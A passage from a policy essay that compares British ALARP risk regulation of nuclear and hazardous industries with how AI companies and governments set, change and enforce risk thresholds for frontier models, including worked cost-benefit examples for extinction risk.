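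This is the closest parallel to ALARP in the European rules for frontier models, and it is stricter in some ways. The exception depends on whether the risk has gone, regardless of cost. One definition of the state of the art, quoted in METR (2025), puts it "beyond best practice", while ONR tells its inspectors not to demand the very highest standard. But the word "often" is open to argument, and a signatory could claim that it need do no more once its risks are acceptable.

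### Company frameworks and American laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is designed to satisfy both the European Code and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI promises to reduce risks "to acceptable levels", and may release a model once the residual risk is within those levels, with a margin of safety. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion. The framework's rules on safety mitigations do not require OpenAI to record why it rejected further safeguards, although an ALARP argument would have to include those reasons.

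Anthropic's policy has more elements of a continuing duty to reduce risk. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, though it tries not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them.

Anthropic also asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to recommend ways of reducing risks further. This is close to the British question "What more can I do?", and it is better for someone other than the developer to answer it. But the policy does not require Anthropic to follow the recommendations or explain why it has not. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, or if a report on highly capable models leaves out important information.

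In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A federal duty for developers to follow their own safety frameworks could make their promises easier to enforce, but it would not turn a promise to keep risk acceptable into a promise to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

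### Good practice in a young industry

ALARP is easiest to apply where an industry has settled standards. A chemical operator can compare its tanks and valves with published codes, but AI developers have few such codes, and the leading companies largely improvise good practice.

If good practice means whatever the largest companies do, competition between them can lower the standard that every other company has to meet. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept from AI so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. HSE avoids this problem by deciding for itself which standards count as good practice. An ALARP duty for AI would need somebody to do the same.

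Safety engineers have doubts about ALARP even in established industries. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), written for process plants, says that companies typically treat ALARP as a "tick-box" exercise at the end of a project, when they confirm that no simple improvements remain. It asks who should propose an improvement, and what happens if nobody can think of one. It also considers whether designers might leave out a precaution so that they have something to add at the end.

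Who should propose improvements is a particularly difficult question for AI, because a developer that does little safety research will know of few possible measures and may easily show that it has adopted them all. A more conscientious developer will discover more that it could be doing. ALARP would therefore work better alongside something like commitment V that required a set amount of research.

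The Association wants engineers to keep using ALARP and to apply it from the first design onwards. It notes that HSE expects new plants to be safer than old ones because they benefit from new knowledge. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would have to explain any way in which a new model was less safe than its predecessor.

### The cost of losing a race

A developer may object that a safeguard's main drawback is delay, which a competitor can use to get ahead. Companies take this concern seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own as they approached dangerous limits. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

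Part of this objection would carry little weight under British rules. HSE does not consider an operator's size or financial position when weighing costs, according to training slides from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019). Some lost profit does count as a cost, but a developer could not refuse a safeguard simply because it was short of money or wanted to keep its lead.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, those with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Under HSE's withdrawn circular for hazardous installations, an operator would subtract the extra danger this creates from the benefit of pausing.

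Suppose a delay would lower the chance that a developer's model causes a disaster with a million deaths by 2 in 100,000. On average this prevents 20 deaths, a benefit valued at £40m. If the developer must spend up to 10 times the benefit, it would have to accept a delay costing up to £400m. Now suppose the delay would also raise the chance of such a disaster at a less careful competitor by 1.5 in 100,000. The net benefit falls to 5 deaths prevented, and the most the developer would have to spend falls to £100m. The developer would then have to accept a delay costing £300m only if the added risk from the competitor were left out of the calculation.

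Estimating this second effect would be very hard, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. A British operator would bear the burden of proof, but Anthropic's policy has a weaker check. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, its risk report must include an analysis of their capabilities and safeguards. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and the trust must approve the report.

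Competition between developers is a better argument against imposing ALARP on one developer than against imposing it on all of them. If every developer had to adopt the same safeguard, none would fall far behind the others. But a law in one country cannot bind every developer, and British law would apply to few of the leading ones.

### One chance in a million of human extinction

HSE's circular counted people outside a plant's boundary as well as its workers. For a frontier model, the people outside could be everyone in the world, most of whom can't vote in the country that regulates the developer. How much further the developer must reduce risk depends heavily on whether the regulator counts them.

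Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of human extinction in a given year by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the number of deaths it prevents, on average, is

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000.

At £2m each, these are worth £16bn. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard if it cost more than that, but with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160bn. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* is about the conflict between these two tests. The factor can also be higher than 10. Slides for a meeting of British pipeline operators, UKOPA (2006), say it is "rarely" above about 30, which would make the maximum £480bn.

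If the regulator counted only the roughly 69 million people in the United Kingdom, the safeguard would prevent 69 deaths, a benefit worth £138m. The developer could then refuse to spend more than about £1.4bn, even though the danger was the same.

Counting everyone makes the test extraordinarily demanding. Suppose a six-month delay costs a developer £5bn. With a factor of 10, the delay is compulsory if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

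£5bn ÷ (8 billion × £2m × 10) ≈ 3 in 100 million.

The developer would have to prove that a precaution's real effect was even smaller than this, and nobody can measure an effect so small. Almost any precaution that might plausibly help prevent extinction could therefore become compulsory, and the developer might run out of money before it had taken them all.

HSE expects operators to vary their assumptions and see how the answer changes. If the safeguard might lower the chance of extinction by between one in a million and one in a billion, the maximum spending ranges from £160bn to £160m. That range is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to spend £5bn.

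The £2m figure is also unreliable for larger reductions in risk, because it is based on small changes that people can afford to pay for. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth £160 trillion before applying any factor, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. The figure also leaves out everyone who would otherwise be born later. HSE in effect discounts future safety benefits by about 1.5% a year, and by less after 30 years, but its method was not designed to value the existence of future generations.

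HSE might not do the calculation at all, because it did not accept cost-benefit arguments for intolerable risks. A safeguard can remove a yearly risk of one in a million only if the risk was at least that large to begin with. A risk of that size is 800,000 times the limit we get by extending HSE's criterion for large accidents to the whole population. By the limits for individuals, however, it is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. A regulator would have to choose between these limits before it could say whether ALARP applied.

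The example shows that the arithmetic is unusable for extinction, but the duty can still be useful because a regulator could ask a developer what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it had not done it. If the developer replied that a well-tested safeguard was too expensive, the £16bn would be a reason to doubt the answer, unless the safeguard's effect was extremely small.

### When reducing the risk is too expensive

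Under the Edwards test, as HSE quotes it, a serious risk can look "insignificant" if the sacrifice needed to reduce it is very large. This is a bigger problem for disasters that would kill thousands of people than for extinction, where the number of deaths would outweigh almost any sacrifice.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and the only way to reduce the risk is to withdraw the model, at a cost of £5bn a year. Withdrawal would prevent an average of 10 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £20m. The cost is 250 times the benefit, so a developer subject only to ALARP could keep the model in use.

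HSE's criterion for large accidents, extended to 10,000 deaths, allows a frequency of one in a million per year. The model's risk is a thousand times higher, so under the full British scheme the developer could not cite the cost of withdrawal to justify the risk. An ALARP duty for AI would need an upper limit of this kind. The capability thresholds that most companies have adopted would not provide one, because they do not limit how much risk may remain after safeguards.

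## Who sets the limit and who must show it is met

In Britain, a public regulator publishes limits on risk, and the operator must show that it has reduced its risks far enough. Inspectors and courts can stop an operator that has not. The Seoul commitments leave all of this to the AI company, which sets its thresholds "with input from trusted actors", judges whether a model has crossed one, and may change the thresholds if it explains the change publicly.

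Both arrangements face calls for change. British ministers want to take part of the decision away from the nuclear regulators. In November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that no company could set alone.

### Who can stop a plant or a model

Most of ONR's numerical limits are policy, but two are law. The radiation regulations limit a worker's dose to 20 mSv a year and a member of the public's to 1 mSv. At the usual rate of a 5% risk of death per sievert (1,000 mSv), which Fingleton also uses, the two limits correspond to yearly risks of

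20/1,000 × 5% = 1/1,000 and 1/1,000 × 5% = 1/20,000.

The first equals HSE's upper limit for workers, and the second is half its upper limit for the public. The law therefore already sets a maximum for radiation exposure. The British dispute is mainly about the lower boundary, where a regulator stops asking for further risk reduction.

If a site exceeds one of ONR's upper limits, ONR will consider shutting it down or restricting what it does. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector can also issue a prohibition notice, which stops work that risks serious injury. The employer may appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force until the appeal is decided.

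When an AI developer and an outside expert disagree about a Seoul threshold, the model stays in use. The signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing their models' risks, so they can keep this promise without involving any outsiders.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the state cannot choose the risk limit, since the developer writes the framework. The developer can also change it by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

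### Recommendation 6

Fingleton argued in the 2025 Review that the government should define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry and that regulators should apply the definition. Deciding what is tolerable means judging how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, which he considered a job for ministers. Regulators had taken it on only because ministers had not given them enough clarity.

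He had a good example from 2006, when the nuclear inspectors lowered their dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Falling doses are reasonable evidence of what operators can achieve, but they provide little evidence of what the public will tolerate, which is what the lower limit is meant to represent.

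Under recommendation 6, ministers would define the terms and review them periodically. They would also use a power in the Energy Act 2013 to direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. The Environment Agency would receive a similar direction.

The direction would shift the burden of proof. Currently, even an operator in the bottom region must be able to prove that it has done everything reasonably practicable. Under the direction, ONR would presume that it had, and an inspector would need compelling reasons to ask for another safeguard. Fingleton considered going further by creating a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would count as ALARP, but decided that a direction would be enough. A direction to ONR would not amend the 1974 Act, so a court could presumably still convict an operator that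 ONR had presumed compliant, though ONR would have little reason to bring such a case.

The UK Government accepted the aim in March 2026 but changed who would decide. It promised an independent expert panel to define HSE's terms for the nuclear industry and report by June. The panel would not revise HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the standard assumption that even the smallest dose raises the risk of cancer. Regulators would "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's advice, and ministers might take further action if they disliked the result.

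This is an odd way to carry out the recommendation. If tolerability depends on what society values, ministers or Parliament have a stronger claim to judge it than a panel of experts, and if it is a technical question, ONR already employs experts. The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions, so ONR would weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as apply the panel's judgement.

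Ministers also want a new Nuclear Commission to settle individual disputes when regulators cannot agree. Fingleton wanted the commission to hear the arguments in public unless national security prevented this. ONR supports the proposal, according to World Nuclear News.

### The late panel

ONR proposed its own new figures for the lower boundary on 27 July 2026, while it was still waiting for the panel's findings. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, from the same month, those findings were supposed to "directly inform" the new principles.

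Wangmo's September article mentions "risk definitions" that were more than 90 days overdue. These are probably the panel's, since the delay fits its deadline of 30 June. The panel appears to have published no findings by early December. A different body, whose terms of reference are in ONR's *Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel*, holds the government, regulators and industry to the reform programme. Its job is to advise on delivery, not to define tolerable risk.

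If ONR publishes its principles in December as planned, it will have moved the lower boundary on its own authority, a practice Fingleton wanted to end. The industry may not mind, since the change is in the direction he wanted.

Authority over what counts as good practice may matter more than the panel, because far more decisions depend on good practice than on the numerical limits. Fingleton found that operators treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements, and wanted them to identify relevant good practice themselves. The government agreed. On 30 September ONR published a policy emphasising that good practice is a regulatory concept and that no law prescribes it. The policy lists sources inspectors may use to identify it, including other industries. Inspectors therefore still form their own view of what counts, although operators now have more encouragement to challenge it.

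### Can the government judge its own projects?

In the October briefing that nuclear-news reposted, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object mainly to the evidence behind the reforms. They complain that Fingleton called current interpretations of nuclear risk "overly cautious" without making the evidence easy to check. His main text does omit references for the consultation responses and the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. This was probably a sensible way to get engineers to criticise their regulator, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the cases are typical.

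Some of his evidence is easy to check. ONR's old objective for people living off the site was 0.02 mSv a year, and the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, which is 130 times as much. This comparison makes the objective look very strict, but it does not show how much extra radiation an operator may impose on its neighbours. Stirling and Johnstone argue that events have often forced people to acknowledge nuclear risks they had at first denied.

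Stirling and Johnstone also complain that neither Fingleton's taskforce nor the government compared nuclear power with its alternatives. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. HSE thought society could demand a lower risk from nuclear power because it has a choice about using it. If so, ministers who made that choice without a published comparison are not well placed to say how much risk is tolerable.

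Ministers also have an interest in the outcome. At a May meeting with the energy department, minuted in DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026), campaign groups alleged a conflict of interest because the department promotes nuclear projects, holds a large stake in the Sizewell C power station and would soon approve some of the planning details for such projects. Officials replied that separate teams handle promotion and approval.

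The groups were talking about planning, but their objection applies at least as well to recommendation 6. Fingleton named three departments to carry it out, including DESNZ and the Ministry of Defence, which needs reactors for its submarines. Separate teams are less of a safeguard when a department's own ministers have to approve a general policy.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, to which the United Kingdom is a party, requires an effective separation between nuclear regulators and bodies that promote nuclear energy. A steer from the Prime Minister, quoted in Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment*, asked regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. The government could cite that independence as evidence of separation, but an inspector who decides every case independently may still have to apply a limit that the project's promoter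 has loosened.

But Fingleton is right that the question is political. Voters can remove ministers but not inspectors, and HSE itself wanted Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. A vote in Parliament on a definition that ONR had analysed in public would answer more of the objections than a ministerial direction or a panel of experts.

### How AI companies have changed their thresholds

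HSE's upper limits for individuals have not changed since at least 1992, while Anthropic has published at least six versions of its policy since September 2023. Frequent revision is reasonable when the models change every few months, and a company that never revised its first guesses would probably be less safe. It is more worrying when a company changes a limit just as that limit is about to restrict it.

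OpenAI's first framework set "medium" as the highest grade of risk that could remain after safeguards. Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI's leadership decides, with advice from an internal safety group, whether the remaining risk is low enough. A company could apply either test strictly, but the second depends more on the company's judgement.

In the same revision OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its severe risks and chose to handle it through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If two companies both followed the last condition, they could not keep lowering their safeguards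 in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But one careless company could still draw the rest down towards its own level. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third level of protection to a model. The security standard for that level would no longer cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who is also sceptical of safety cases, objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. If no AI company could yet stop such an insider, which may be true, the old standard would have served its purpose by showing that Anthropic was not ready.

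The largest change was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its unconditional promise to pause. Whatever the merits of its argument about less careful competitors, under the new policy the company also judges whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk. Even ONR may not make that judgment for a risk above a legal dose limit.

A company can also keep the wording of a threshold but dispute whether a model has reached it. Anthropic and METR disagreed in this way about the threshold for automated research. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it almost four months before the company announced that it had. This was better than secrecy, since METR saw the full report and could say what it thought, but its opinion had no formal effect. If ONR had held the same opinion about a reactor, the operator would have had to persuade ONR or challenge it.

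All of these changes seem compatible with the Seoul text, which lets companies revise their thresholds as long as they explain the changes. The text does not require anyone outside the company to find the explanation convincing.

### Moving the decision outside the company

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. Fingleton makes a similar argument, but he was choosing between two public bodies, whereas the choice for AI is still between a public body and the company that profits from the model. A government that took over the decision would soon face the difficulty seen in Britain, because most governments with leading AI companies also want those companies to grow.

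In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would give the government power to block risky training. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators in their laboratories. The companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

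Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different arrangement on 30 November, as The Next Web reported. Under it, AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A laboratory could pass a limit only by showing that it had adequate safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who shows that it is met | Who can stop the activity |
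|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulation | ONR, or the law for some doses | The operator | ONR or a court |
| Recommendation 6 | Ministers | The operator, with a presumption in its favour at low risk | ONR or a court |
| Seoul commitments | Each company | The company, to its own satisfaction | The company |
| Koessler and colleagues | Preferably a regulator | The company, with outside checks on its estimates | A regulator, if the law allows |
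| Amodei | The government, by deciding what to block | The company, with outside testers | The government |
| Altman and Brockman | The laboratories together | The laboratory that wants to go further | The laboratories, by keeping their agreement |

Amodei's proposal is the closest of the three to British practice, but it would let a government block a training run, whereas a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts. Under a power to block, a run may go ahead if officials are slow or unsure. If outside testers were 70% confident that a run was safe, a developer that had to prove safety would probably have to wait, but officials who had to prove danger might not be able to stop it. Legislators would therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof as well as create the power to block.

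Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that a leading company will favour rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. This is a good reason to let others help write the rules, as HSE did when it put its own limits through consultations and public inquiries. It is a weaker reason for letting each company set its own limit, because that gives the industry even more control.

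Altman and Brockman's limits would at least be harder to reinterpret than phrases like "significantly help". They suggested using perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

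Even if a model's abilities could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards for models beyond a capability threshold were adequate. If each laboratory decided for itself, the agreement would set the point at which a company must argue that its safeguards are adequate, but the company would judge its own argument. Giving the decision to an outside body with the power to refuse permission would make the arrangement much more like British licensing.
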